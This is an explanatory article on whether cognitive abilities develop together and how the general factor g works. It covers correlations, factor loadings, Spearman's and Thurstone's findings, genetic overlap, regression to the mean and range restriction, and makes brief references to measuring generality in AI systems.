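# Do Cognitive Abilities Develop Together, and What Can a Narrow Test Reveal About General Ability?

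## What does it mean for abilities to develop together?

Cognitive abilities are lasting capacities to do particular kinds of mental task, such as recalling a list, following an argument or rotating a shape in the mind. Psychologists cannot observe these abilities directly, so they infer them from performance on tests, which are sets of tasks with fixed instructions and scoring. Luck, fatigue or coaching can make a single score too high or too low. Psychologists have long asked whether different abilities go together, and why. The answer matters because tests are short, and people want to know about much more than one test can sample.

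People often judge one ability by another. A teacher who sees a pupil excel at physics expects that pupil to cope with Latin, and an employer may read a mathematics degree as a sign that the applicant can write a clear report. The same reasoning once made chess look like a test of general intelligence. The teacher's inference works only if the physics marks reflect a lasting ability and not one good day, pupils who do well in physics also tend to do well in Latin, and this pupil resembles the pupils from whom the teacher learned that tendency. A narrow test, which samples a single kind of task, can then indicate ability at many other tasks. The inference does not require that studying physics improves anyone's Latin, although a teacher who assigned extra physics for that purpose would be assuming that it does.

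### Four senses of "together"

Abilities can be correlated across individuals, so that people who score high on one test tend to score high on another. Researchers can check this by testing many people once. Abilities can also grow in step within one individual, so that a child's reasoning improves in the same months as her memory, and only repeated testing of the same child can show that. Abilities may also have evolved together, with the lineages that gained one also gaining others. Biologists study this by comparing species. As engineers train a machine, its scores on several kinds of task may also rise together.

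Researchers usually measure how closely two abilities go together with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. A correlation of 1 means that a person's standing on one measure exactly determines their standing on the other, while 0 means that it doesn't help predict whether they stand high or low on the other. If two tests correlate 0.5, people who score one standard deviation above the mean on the first (ahead of roughly 84 percent of the group, if scores follow a bell curve) score on average half a standard deviation above the mean on the second.

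Two traits can both increase with age without being closely related among children of the same age. *Computational Models of Readers' Apperceptive Mass*, drawing on earlier studies, estimates that an average child who reads about 20 minutes a day knows about 5,000 root words in second grade, 8,000 in fifth grade and at most 15,000 in twelfth. Children also get taller through most of those years, so height and vocabulary would be strongly correlated in a sample of schoolchildren of all ages. Among children of the same age, the correlation nearly disappears. In *Weakening of the cognition and height association from 1957 to 2018*, Bann, Wright and colleagues (2023) compared four groups of British children and found that the correlation between height and verbal reasoning at age 10 or 11 was only 0.17 among those born in 1958 and 0.08 among those born in 2001.

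Adults show much the same pattern. *Common Genetic Variants Explain the Majority of the Correlation Between Height and Intelligence* (Marioni, Batty and colleagues, 2014) found a correlation of 0.16 among about 10,000 Scots between height and a general score that combined vocabulary with three other tests. On that basis, a man 7 centimeters taller than average would be expected to score about a sixth of a standard deviation higher, too little to notice. Vocabulary also keeps growing long after height stops. *How Many Words Do We Know?* (Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues, 2016) estimates that an average American 20-year-old knows 42,000 words (counting dictionary headwords, a more generous unit than root words) and learns another 6,000 by age 60. Height and vocabulary both increase with age in children, so comparing people of the same age removes the part of the correlation that age produces.

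Two measures can also be positively correlated across people but negatively correlated within each person. Pupils with plenty of free time may do more physics and more Latin than pupils who have jobs, so time spent on the two subjects is positively correlated across pupils. But when a pupil spends an evening on one subject, that leaves less time for the other. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* identifies this kind of dependence on one resource as the main theoretical reason why relations between persons differ from relations within a person. It gives height and weight as an example of a pair that rise together both across people and within a person.

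Comparisons between species need the same caution, because a pattern across species can reverse within one of them. Elephants outlive mice, but large dogs tend to die younger than small ones. As with the growing child, a machine's scores in arithmetic and translation may both rise during training because both depend on the amount of training. That doesn't establish whether, among finished systems with equal training, those better at translation are also better at arithmetic.

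### From a table of correlations to a general factor

When all the tests in a set correlate positively across the members of a population, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. Charles Spearman reported this pattern for human mental tests in 1904. Psychologists commonly summarize it with a factor, which is an unmeasured variable that the analyst introduces to account for the correlations among the measured ones. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. A loading of 0 means that the test shares nothing with the factor, and a loading of 1 means that it shares everything.

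A small invented example makes the procedure visible. The Personality Project's *Constructs, Components, and Factor models*, a textbook chapter, builds a correlation table from loadings fixed in advance and then asks whether an analyst who sees only the table could recover them. These are the correlations among its first four tests, with names added for illustration:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
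|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Arithmetic | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Puzzles | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Memory | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

If one factor accounts for the whole table, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings. Vocabulary correlates 0.72 with arithmetic and 0.63 with puzzles, and arithmetic correlates 0.56 with puzzles. Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the third leaves the square of vocabulary's loading, 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so that loading is 0.9. Dividing vocabulary's correlations with the other tests by 0.9 gives loadings of 0.8 for arithmetic, 0.7 for puzzles and 0.6 for memory.

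We can check these loadings against the two correlations we haven't used yet. Arithmetic and memory should correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and puzzles and memory at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Both match the table. Real data never fit this neatly, so software searches for the loadings that leave the smallest differences between the predicted and observed correlations.

The square of a test's loading is the share of the test's variation that the factor accounts for. That share is 81 percent for vocabulary and 36 percent for memory, and the rest is specific to the test or due to error. Of the four tests, vocabulary on its own therefore provides the most information about the factor.

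Many studies instead report a first principal component, often also calling it a general factor. This is the weighted sum of the test scores that captures the most variation among the people tested. The Personality Project chapter explains that a component is computed from the scores, whereas the factor model treats the scores as partly produced by the factor. In the four-test table, the first principal component has loadings of 0.89, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.73 and captures 67 percent of the variation, compared with 57.5 percent for the factor. The component captures more because it also includes variation specific to each test. This raises the lowest loadings most, with memory going from 0.6 on the factor to 0.73 on the component.

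Any table of scores also has a first principal component. Even with four unrelated tests, it would capture 25 percent of the variation, so that is the baseline for comparison. In the Scottish sample, Marioni and colleagues used tests of processing speed, memory for a story, verbal fluency and vocabulary. Their first component captured 45 percent, with loadings between 0.64 and 0.72. That is well above the baseline and well below the figure for the toy table, and it corresponds to an average correlation between tests of a little under 0.3.

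### What a factor describes

Correlations between test scores come from differences between people, and so does any factor that an analyst extracts from them. If every pupil in a school had exactly the same all-purpose reasoning capacity and used it on every test, that capacity could not produce any correlation between tests, because no pupil would have more of it than another. A general factor describes how members of the tested population differ rather than a part of any one person's mind, and finding one does not show that such a part exists.

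*Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues, 2020) reports on 101 adults in their twenties and early thirties who each completed nine speed and memory tasks on about 100 days. The researchers could therefore compute correlations across one person's days as well as across people. The general factor was much weaker within persons, and weaker still once they removed the gradual gains from practice. When they used the relations found between people to predict a person's daily score on one task from the other eight, the predictions for almost all the tasks were no better than guessing that person's own average. However, the study measured daily fluctuations in adults, not how abilities develop.

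In one of the four studies in *Beyond Structure and Change* (Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues, 2026), 313 pupils in Cyprus, aged about 6 to 11 at the start, took tests of attention, working memory and two kinds of reasoning three times, a year apart. A broad general dimension appeared each time, and children largely kept their relative positions on it, with scores correlating at least 0.7 over two years. But when age and starting level were accounted for, gains in the four areas were practically uncorrelated, with an average correlation of 0.03 in the first year and −0.04 in the second. The children who gained unusually fast in one year were also not the ones who did so in the next.

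Part of that result is probably noise, since a gain is the difference between two scores and includes the measurement errors in both. Another study in the same paper, of children aged 4 to 12, did find a common dimension that accounted for 41 percent of the variation in one-year change. How closely a child's abilities develop together seems to depend on the child's age and the interval studied. The Cypriot data show that we can't infer how closely they do so from a general factor, even a strong and stable one.

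The dependence on a population is more awkward outside human testing. Researchers write *g* for the general factor across individuals of one species and *G* for the general factor across species, and the two may differ. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) point out in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* that artificial systems have no natural population. An analyst who adds or drops a few systems changes the group and may also change the factor.

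Their remedy is a measure of generality that can be applied to a single agent without comparing it to others. It counts an agent as fully general if the agent can do all tasks up to some level of difficulty, even if that level is low. They illustrate it with two imaginary agents that both average 0.625 over the same tasks. The first scores above zero on every task but fails every item from one subject area, whichever task the item appears in. The second consistently solves the easy items in every subject and does much worse on the hard ones. By this measure the second agent is more general, even though its scores vary more from task to task. The measure requires a defensible scale of difficulty.

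### One general capacity or many modules

Researchers disagree about how the minds behind these statistics are built. At one extreme is the view that a single general capacity enters into every mental task. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes Spearman's version, in which general intelligence is real and explains why people differ, as still dominant in intelligence research and tremendously popular in common-sense thinking. If this view is right, almost any demanding test measures the same capacity, with more or less noise, and the teacher's inference from physics to Latin is sound.

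The opposite extreme is a mind made of modules. A module is a part of a mind, brain or body that works, develops or evolves largely independently of the rest. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) brought the word into general use, defined it more strictly as a system that has little access to the rest of what a person knows. The standard example is a visual illusion in which two lines still look unequal to a viewer who has just measured them and found them equal. Fodor confined modules to peripheral systems such as perception. Evolutionary psychologists later loosened the definition and argued that modules make up far more of the mind than Fodor allowed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009). The anthropologist Dan Sperber (2001), in *In defense of massive modularity*, calls his own proposal of this kind "extremist".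 Proposed modules range from an intuitive grasp of physics to narrower ones such as the detection of cheaters and the fear of snakes.

The positive manifold is consistent with both a single capacity and separate modules, because separate modules would also correlate across people if good nutrition or schooling improved all of them at once. Biologists have had the same argument. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, treated the existence of general intelligence as a major evolutionary puzzle. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, replied that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait, and that a pattern of variation in behavior does not reveal whether the underlying processes are specialized. They are right about the logic, but a general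 capacity may still exist, and other evidence could reveal it. Training that improved abilities nobody had practiced would be evidence for a general capacity, while a brain injury that removed one ability and spared the rest would be evidence against it.

Few researchers need to defend either extreme. The philosopher Peter Carruthers describes a spectrum of modular views and holds that the mind is "massively, but by no means wholly, modular". *What Is IQ?* treats an IQ score as an index of several specific abilities, with no general intelligence underlying it, but accepts that the tests correlate. On views like these, the teacher could infer a great deal from a physics mark about how well the pupil would do in chemistry, something about Latin, and almost nothing about how well the pupil remembers faces.

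## Do human mental abilities rise and fall together?

Some of the earliest measurements of whether pupils who are good at mathematics also tend to be good at Latin came from English schools. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, tested 123 people: children at a village school in Berkshire, boys at a preparatory school for Harrow, and 26 adults. He measured the smallest difference they could detect between two musical tones and, in some groups, between two weights or two shades of gray. He then compared the children's results with their examination ranks or with other people's judgments of how clever and sensible they were.

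At the preparatory school, every pair of measures correlated positively:

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
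| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

Spearman noticed that the correlations fall in nearly the same order in every column, which is what a single factor would produce. If each correlation is the product of two loadings, dividing a subject's correlation with classics by its correlation with mathematics cancels that subject's loading, so the ratio should be the same for every subject. The ratio is 1.24 for French, 1.22 for English and 1.24 for music, but 1.47 for pitch. The pitch correlations come from only 22 boys, so the discrepancy could easily be chance.

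Measurement error makes two sets of scores correlate less than the abilities behind them, so Spearman devised a correction. He divided the average correlation between two sets of measures by the square root of the product of the average correlations within each set. Among the 24 oldest children at the village school, ratings of intelligence correlated 0.38 on average with the sensory tests. The ratings correlated 0.55 with one another, and the sensory tests 0.25. The square root of 0.55 × 0.25 is 0.37, so the corrected correlation is slightly above 1. Spearman concluded that the ratings had the same thing in common as the sensory tests did.

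To check the formula, Spearman had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their results correlated only 0.52, and the correction raised this to 1.00, as it should have. The formula works, but no real correlation can exceed 1, and the corrected figure from 24 children is very imprecise. Spearman also had to account for a large testing program at Columbia University, where students' test scores correlated only 0.06 on average with their course standing. University students have already passed through selection, so they differ less in ability than people in general do. This lowers correlations and probably explains part of the gap.

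Spearman theorized that dissimilar mental activities correlate only because they all depend, to varying degrees, on one common function. He had to specify "dissimilar" because his own data contained an exception. Two Latin tests correlated 0.66 with each other and two French tests 0.71, while the Latin tests correlated 0.59 with the French ones. Correcting for measurement error raises that last figure to 0.86, still short of 1. By Spearman's calculation, about a quarter of what the two Latin tests had in common was not shared with the French tests.

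### Thurstone's separate abilities

Clusters like the one in Latin turned out to be common. Vocabulary, for instance, correlates more strongly with reading comprehension than with mentally rotating shapes. In 1938, after giving 56 tests to college volunteers, the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed replacing the general factor with several "primary mental abilities". His method described the scores with factors that did not correlate with one another. Jensen (1984) explains in *General Intelligence Factor* that this method could not produce a general factor, because it divided what all the tests had in common among the separate abilities.

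In the next large study, *Factorial Studies of Intelligence*, Thurstone and Thurstone (1941) gave 60 tests to 1,154 eighth-graders at 15 Chicago schools over eleven one-hour sessions. They analyzed the scores of the 710 children with complete records and considered six abilities well established: verbal comprehension, word fluency, spatial ability, number, rote memory and induction (finding the rule behind a series).

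The distinctions could be fine enough to separate two tests about synonyms. In one, children picked the correct synonym for a word from a printed list. This depended on knowing words, and the test had a loading of 0.68 on verbal comprehension and practically zero on word fluency. In the other, they had to think of three synonyms for each of a series of easy adjectives. This depended on producing words quickly, and the test had a loading of 0.51 on word fluency and practically zero on verbal comprehension.

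But the primary abilities correlated. Once the Thurstones allowed for this and analyzed the correlations among the abilities in the same way as correlations among tests, they found a general factor, which they thought might be Spearman's. Induction was most closely related to it, while rote memory had low correlations with all the other abilities. *Factorial analysis of Thurstone's seven primary abilities* (1943) also reports a general factor among 170 engineering freshmen.

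The Thurstones still objected to summing up a child in one number. They accepted an IQ as an average of several tests but not as a measure of a basic unity in the mind, and they wanted schools to use a profile of separate scores. They also warned that what a test measures depends on who takes it. A vocabulary test for schoolchildren, if given to college graduates who know all the words, might measure only their speed.

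### A hierarchy, with or without a top

By the end of the twentieth century, most researchers had settled on a hierarchy of abilities. In *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), the psychologist John Carroll reanalyzed more than 460 sets of test data and arranged abilities in three levels. *Giftedness* (2026) describes these levels as more than 70 narrow abilities at the bottom, eight broad ones in the middle and *g* at the top. The broad abilities include fluid intelligence, which is reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and crystallized intelligence, which is mostly acquired knowledge.

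Raymond Cattell and John Horn had already developed a theory around those two broad abilities, and psychologists now usually combine it with Carroll's work in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (McGrew, 2023) recounts how the test developer Richard Woodcock persuaded Horn and Carroll to accept a shared label in 1999, largely so that people working on two new IQ tests could communicate. The two still had a serious disagreement, because Horn rejected *g* and Carroll defended it. Even Carroll wrote that it remained an open question whether *g* was real or "merely a mathematical artifact".

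Researchers can disagree about general ability while looking at the same correlations. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, point out that any table of only positive correlations yields a general factor (*g*), as a matter of algebra. A model with correlated broad abilities and no *g* can usually describe the same data.

Critics also noted that the support for the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model was circular, because successive editions of the Woodcock-Johnson tests followed the theory and researchers then used data from those tests to confirm it. McGrew, who helped develop the tests, concedes that the criticism was fair in the early years. He considers it moot now, citing an analysis of six batteries from different developers that supported the model's classification of 65 of 66 tests.

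### Does *g* depend on the choice of tests?

Horn thought of the general factor as a mixture that changed with the tests in the battery. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) tested this in *Just one g* with 436 adults aged 18 to 79, mostly twins who had grown up apart and their spouses and relatives. The participants took 42 tests from three batteries, which different groups of psychologists had developed with different ideas about intelligence. The researchers extracted a general factor from each battery separately, and the estimated correlations between the three factors were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

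These are correlations between factors, from which the model has removed measurement error and whatever is specific to each test, so ordinary total scores would correlate less strongly. The result is still strong evidence against the view that each battery produces its own *g*.

However, the batteries were less independent than their separate origins suggest, because each tested vocabulary, arithmetic, memory and reasoning with shapes. If psychologists tend to test the same things, their general factors will agree even if a broader selection of tests would have produced a different one. Johnson and colleagues replied that no two tasks were identical and that the batteries differed in emphasis and format. One leaned toward verbal knowledge, another leaned toward nonverbal reasoning, and the third mostly asked for free answers instead of multiple choice. This answers the concern about duplicate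 questions, but not the broader concern about what psychologists choose to test.

The study covered a narrower range of abilities than the original batteries did. To save time and avoid duplication, the researchers left out tests of auditory ability, originality, drawing and social perception, among others. They also dropped a test of esthetic judgment because they considered it not directly relevant to cognitive ability. The omitted tests were among those most likely to show whether *g* extends beyond the abilities usually tested.

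A second study, *Still just 1 g* (Johnson, te Nijenhuis and Bouchard, 2008), analyzed five batteries that 500 Dutch seamen had taken, with many tests of perception and dexterity and few verbal ones. Nearly all the general factors correlated at least 0.95 with one another, although the men were similar in age and had a somewhat restricted range of ability. The exception was the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which has four very similar sets of pattern puzzles. Its general factor correlated as little as 0.77 with the others. Variety within a battery seems to matter more than its particular contents, and a battery with only one kind of task produces a general factor that partly reflects that task.

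The number of tests also matters. Major (2010), in *The dependability of the general factor of intelligence*, drew random batteries of two, four and eight tests from the same twin data, then added other tests one at a time to see how much the added tests' loadings changed. Most of the variation in loadings came from differences between the added tests, so a test's loading depends mostly on the test itself. But Major judged that general factors from these small batteries were too inaccurate for theoretical research, especially when the analyst used a first principal component.

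### How much *g* leaves out

Researchers usually attribute about half of the variation in test scores to *g*. Kovacs and Conway cite estimates of 40 and 50 percent, and *Transcriptome-wide and stratified genomic structural equation modeling identify neurobiological pathways* gives a range of 40 to 60 percent. Some published figures are probably too high because they treat the first principal component as *g*, which overstates *g*'s share. Major cites a literature survey in which 27 of 55 exploratory analyses did this.

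The figure varies greatly between tests. In the twin study, the highest loading was 0.85, for a test about relationships in a family tree. The three vocabulary tests followed at 0.81 or 0.82. A slightly modified version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of abstract pattern puzzles that many psychologists regard as the best single measure of *g*, had a loading of only 0.67. The lowest loading was 0.31, for a test of tracing a path through a grid of dots. The squares of all 42 loadings average 38 percent, so *g* accounted for well under half of the differences between people on a typical test in that study.

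The remainder includes error, the quirks of single tests, and what similar tests share, such as the verbal knowledge common to vocabulary and proverbs. Johnson and colleagues found that the parts outside *g* also correlated from one battery to another, and that tests could measure them about as reliably as *g*. Someone who does better on one mental rotation test than their general level would predict is likely to do so on another.

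Adding up scores on many different tests increases the share of variation due to *g*, because the parts specific to each test tend to cancel out while the part they have in common accumulates. Reynolds, Floyd and Niileksela (2013), in *How well is psychometric g indexed by global composites?*, found that *g* accounted for 82 to 83 percent of the variation in overall scores on three popular IQ tests. An IQ score is therefore mainly a measure of *g*, even though most of its component tests are not.

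All these figures apply only to the kinds of abilities the batteries sample. None of the 42 tests in the twin study involved recognizing faces or judging melodies, so the near-perfect agreement between its general factors is no evidence that *g* covers those abilities. Among the boys Spearman studied, rank in musical ability correlated between 0.40 and 0.63 with their other results. He estimated its loading on general intelligence at 0.70 after correcting for error, which would leave about half of the variation in musical ability unexplained. He also noted that the best musician in the school was far from the top intellectually. The estimate is rough because there were so few boys and their musical ability was ranked instead of tested.

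### Do abilities separate as people get better or older?

Spearman later found that test scores correlated more strongly among children with special educational needs than among other children. Psychologists call this pattern Spearman's law of diminishing returns, which states that *g* accounts for less of the differences within a group when the group's general level is higher. If the law holds, a single test reveals somewhat less about high scorers' other abilities than about low scorers'.

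The effect seems real in many samples, but modest. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* cites a study of 10,535 Irish schoolchildren that split the pupils into high and low scorers on verbal reasoning and analyzed their results on seven other tests. The first principal component captured 43.6 percent of the variation among the low scorers and 36.2 percent among the high scorers. Splitting the pupils by spatial or numerical ability instead gave gaps of five to seven percentage points. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, found differences in the same direction among British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10, but most were not statistically significant.

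Illness, low motivation or confusion about the language of the test may explain part of the pattern, rather than the structure of abilities. Pupils affected in these ways will do badly on everything and end up among the low scorers. Because some are affected more than others, their scores on different tests rise and fall together. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, showed by simulation that this alone can make *g* look stronger in the low group.

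Theories of development make opposite predictions about how correlations between abilities change with age. Cattell expected them to weaken as children applied their reasoning to different subjects, according to interest and opportunity. Mutualism, the theory that initially unrelated abilities come to correlate because each helps the others grow, implies that they should strengthen. Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025), in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, summarize a systematic review of 21 studies that found no clear trend among children and some signs that *g* becomes stronger in adolescence. By contrast, they describe the support for weaker correlations among people of higher ability as fairly consistent.

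Their own study may explain why the results on age have been so mixed. It followed 17,979 American children from kindergarten to fifth grade, with up to seven rounds of tests in mathematics, reading, science, working memory and cognitive flexibility. Loadings on the general factor stayed about the same, while most loadings on domain-specific factors increased. As they went through school, children came to differ more in ways particular to mathematics or reading, but those subjects stayed about as closely related to general ability. An analysis of *g* alone would miss this. It might also miss changes that reverse with age. *Developmental Differentiation and Binding of Mental Processes with g through the Life-Span*, which covers eight studies of people aged 4 to 85, describes cycles in which particular abilities first become more closely tied to *g* and later vary more independently of it.

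### Shared genes

Abilities might correlate partly because the same genes influence them. Twin studies can test this. If one twin's arithmetic score predicts the other twin's reading score better in identical pairs than in fraternal pairs, then some of the same genes probably affect both abilities. The behavioral geneticists Robert Plomin and Yulia Kovas introduced the phrase "generalist genes" for the idea that most genes that affect one cognitive ability also affect others.

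Researchers can now look for such overlap in DNA. A genome-wide association study estimates how strongly each of a very large number of common genetic variants is associated with scores on a test. Two tests have a high genetic correlation if the variants that go with higher scores on one also tend to go with higher scores on the other. De la Fuente and colleagues (2021) used data from the UK Biobank health study to compare seven tests in this way, and modeled the overlap with a single genetic *g* factor. *Multivariate genomic architecture of cortical thickness and surface area* lists samples ranging from 11,263 people for a tower-rearranging puzzle to 331,679 for a memory game.

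A single factor isn't always enough to explain the genetic overlap between cognitive tests. *Genomic insights into the shared and distinct genetic architecture of cognitive function* (2024) found that a one-factor model fitted genetic data from 12 UK Biobank tests poorly. It scored 0.71 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.96 for a model with three correlated factors. The two most closely related factors had a genetic correlation of 0.65, so they overlapped substantially but were not the same. *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* (2025) likewise describes the best model as a hierarchy with separate verbal and nonverbal factors. Like the Thurstones' results, the genetic data show distinct groups of abilities that correlate with each other.

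Findings like these make it hard to argue that schooling and upbringing alone cause abilities to go together. But shared genetic influence doesn't require a shared ability. In the Scottish study, Marioni and colleagues attributed most of the small correlation between height and intelligence to common genetic variants, and height is not a mental ability. A variant could affect some feature of the brain that matters for every task, several separate systems, or just one ability, such as reading, which then helps others to grow. All three would produce genetic correlations between tests, and a general factor extracted from those correlations would not distinguish them.

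## How much does one test score say about a person's other abilities?

If two tests are correlated, we can use a person's score on one to predict their score on the other. Suppose an arithmetic test and a vocabulary test each have a loading of 0.7 on a general factor (*g*) and have nothing else in common. Their correlation is then the product of their loadings, 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. To predict someone's vocabulary score, we multiply their arithmetic score by 0.49, measuring both in standard deviations from the average. People who score 2 standard deviations above average in arithmetic, higher than about 98 percent of the population, score on average 0.98 standard deviations above the mean in vocabulary.

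Individuals vary widely around that average. The standard deviation of the scatter is √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation. Here it is 0.87, not much less than the 1 for the whole population. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 13 percent of these excellent arithmeticians have below-average vocabularies. About 12 percent score at least 2 standard deviations above average in vocabulary too, compared with 2 percent of people in general. A publisher that hired a hundred of them could count on a good average vocabulary, but any one of them might have a below-average vocabulary.

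### Regression to the mean

Statisticians call the drop from 2 to 0.98 regression to the mean. It does not imply that talent for arithmetic comes at the expense of vocabulary. An arithmetic score combines a contribution from *g* with a remainder, which includes skill specific to arithmetic and luck on the day. Among people who score 2, *g* averages 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. It contributes an average of 0.7 × 1.4 = 0.98 to their arithmetic score, and the remainder contributes the other 1.02. *g* also contributes an average of 0.98 to their vocabulary score. The arithmetic remainder does not raise that score, and the part specific to vocabulary averages zero because these people were chosen only by their arithmetic scores.

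Regression to the mean is therefore unavoidable when we choose people for an extreme score. High scorers tend to have both a high *g* and a large favorable remainder, but only *g* also raises their score on the other test. The best of 1,000 people in arithmetic will typically score about 3.2 standard deviations above average. The best prediction for that person's vocabulary is 3.2 × 0.49 ≈ 1.6 standard deviations above average, a level that around 55 of the 1,000 would exceed.

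People chosen for a vocabulary score of 2 likewise average only 0.98 in arithmetic, and people who do very badly on one test tend to do less badly on the other. Extreme scorers who retake the same test also move toward the average, but by less, because only their luck changes. Coaching for the arithmetic test makes the prediction worse if it raises the remainder without raising *g*. People's scores regress toward the mean of the group they came from, so if all we know about a pupil is that she topped one exam at a selective school, we should expect her other results to fall back toward the school's average, not the country's.

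### What more tests add

Testing someone in more subjects reduces the influence of any one remainder. If each of k tests has a loading of 0.7, their sum correlates with *g* at 0.7√k / √(1 + 0.49(k − 1)). Multiplying that by 0.7 gives its correlation with a new test that also has a loading of 0.7. The last two columns describe people whose sum is 2 standard deviations above average:

| Tests in the sum | Correlation with *g* | Correlation with a new test | Average score on the new test | Share below average on the new test |
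|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 13% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.14 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 1.27 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 4% |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 2.5% |

However many tests we add, their correlation with the new test can't exceed that test's loading of 0.7. The old tests can predict only the part of the new score that depends on *g*, and the remainder accounts for 51 percent of the variation. Five tests provide most of the possible improvement. To do better, a tester needs tests that share some of the new test's remainder, as two tests of mental rotation do. If we want to know how well someone will translate Latin, one French test may add more than several more tests of arithmetic and memory.

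### How uneven ordinary people are

The part of each score that general ability doesn't explain also makes a person's scores uneven. When two tests correlate 0.49, about a third of people score at least one standard deviation higher on one than on the other. The gap between a person's best and worst scores widens as they take more tests, because each test is another chance to do unusually well or badly.

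Schretlen, Munro and colleagues (2003), in *Examining the range of normal intraindividual variability in neuropsychological test performance*, measured the gap between each person's highest and lowest scores in 197 adults without significant health problems. Each person took 15 tests, which produced 32 scores. The gap ranged from 1.6 to 6.1 standard deviations and exceeded 3 for 66 percent of participants. Without each person's two most extreme scores, it still exceeded 3 for 27 percent.

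Gaps this large are about what we should expect if there is a general factor. In the twin study by Johnson and colleagues, *g* accounted for an average of 38 percent of the variation in a test. If the same were true of 32 tests with nothing else in common, the average gap would be about 3.3 standard deviations, and roughly two-thirds of people would have a gap above 3. With completely unrelated tests, the average gap would be 4.1. The comparison is rough, since some of the 32 scores came from the same test, but it shows that people can have very uneven scores even when there is a strong positive manifold.

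Neuropsychologists often treat marked unevenness in a person's test scores as a sign of brain dysfunction. *Intraindividual Variability in Executive Function Performance in Healthy Adults* reports results from six tests of executive function, the set of abilities people use to plan and to control their attention. The gap between a participant's best and worst scores was more than one standard deviation for 96 percent of participants and more than two for 52 percent. More than half scored over one standard deviation below average on at least one test, which clinicians may take as a sign of impairment. Schretlen and colleagues concluded that a diagnosis should depend on a recognizable clinical pattern and not on unevenness alone. Such differences are also common in children, according to Pearson's *WISC-V Interpretive Report* (2020), a sample report for a children's IQ test that Pearson publishes.

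### The range of ability in the group

A correlation of 0.49 in the whole population will be lower in a group whose scores on the first test vary less. Suppose a college admits students by their arithmetic scores, and those scores vary half as much among its students as in the population. The students' predicted vocabulary scores then have a standard deviation of 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.245, while the scatter around the predictions is still 0.87. The total standard deviation of their vocabulary scores is √(0.245² + 0.87²) = 0.91. The correlation among these students is the standard deviation of the predicted scores divided by the total, 0.245 / 0.91 = 0.27.

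In a group where arithmetic scores vary twice as much as in the population, the same steps give a correlation of 0.75. This could be a group that combines young children with adults, or a set of AI systems that range from very weak to very strong. In general, if u is the standard deviation in the new group divided by the one in the original group, the new correlation is:

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

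A given arithmetic score predicts the same vocabulary score in all three groups. Each extra point in arithmetic goes with an extra 0.49 points in vocabulary, and the predictions are off by the same amount in each group. The groups differ in how widely their members' arithmetic scores vary, and therefore in how much of the variation in vocabulary those scores can account for. So a low correlation in a select group is poor evidence that two abilities are unrelated, and a high correlation in a very mixed group doesn't guarantee accurate predictions.

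The statistician Karl Pearson published the formula in 1903. It assumes that the relation between the tests is a straight line, that the scatter is the same at every level, and that people were selected by their scores on the arithmetic test itself. Real data don't fit the first two assumptions perfectly, as Spearman's law of diminishing returns suggests.

The third assumption often fails badly. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) calculated in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that if an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test, the standard deviation of that test's scores among those hired falls from 1 to 0.60. If the employer instead uses an interview that correlates 0.5 with the test, the standard deviation stays at 0.90 or more unless the employer rejects over nine in ten applicants.

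### Predicting performance at school and at work

These calculations are central to a dispute about how well general ability tests predict job performance. In 1998 the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published a summary that put the correlation at 0.51, which was the most influential estimate in the field for decades. If it is right, about 12 percent of applicants who score 2 standard deviations above average on the test would be below-average workers.

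Researchers had observed a correlation of 0.28. The data came from studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, a US government test, and most of the studies compared employees' scores with their supervisors' ratings. Hunter first corrected for inconsistency in the ratings. He assumed that two supervisors' ratings of the same worker would correlate at 0.60, so he divided 0.28 by √0.60 to get 0.36. He then corrected for the narrower range of ability among employees than among applicants, which raised the figure by 42 percent, to 0.51.

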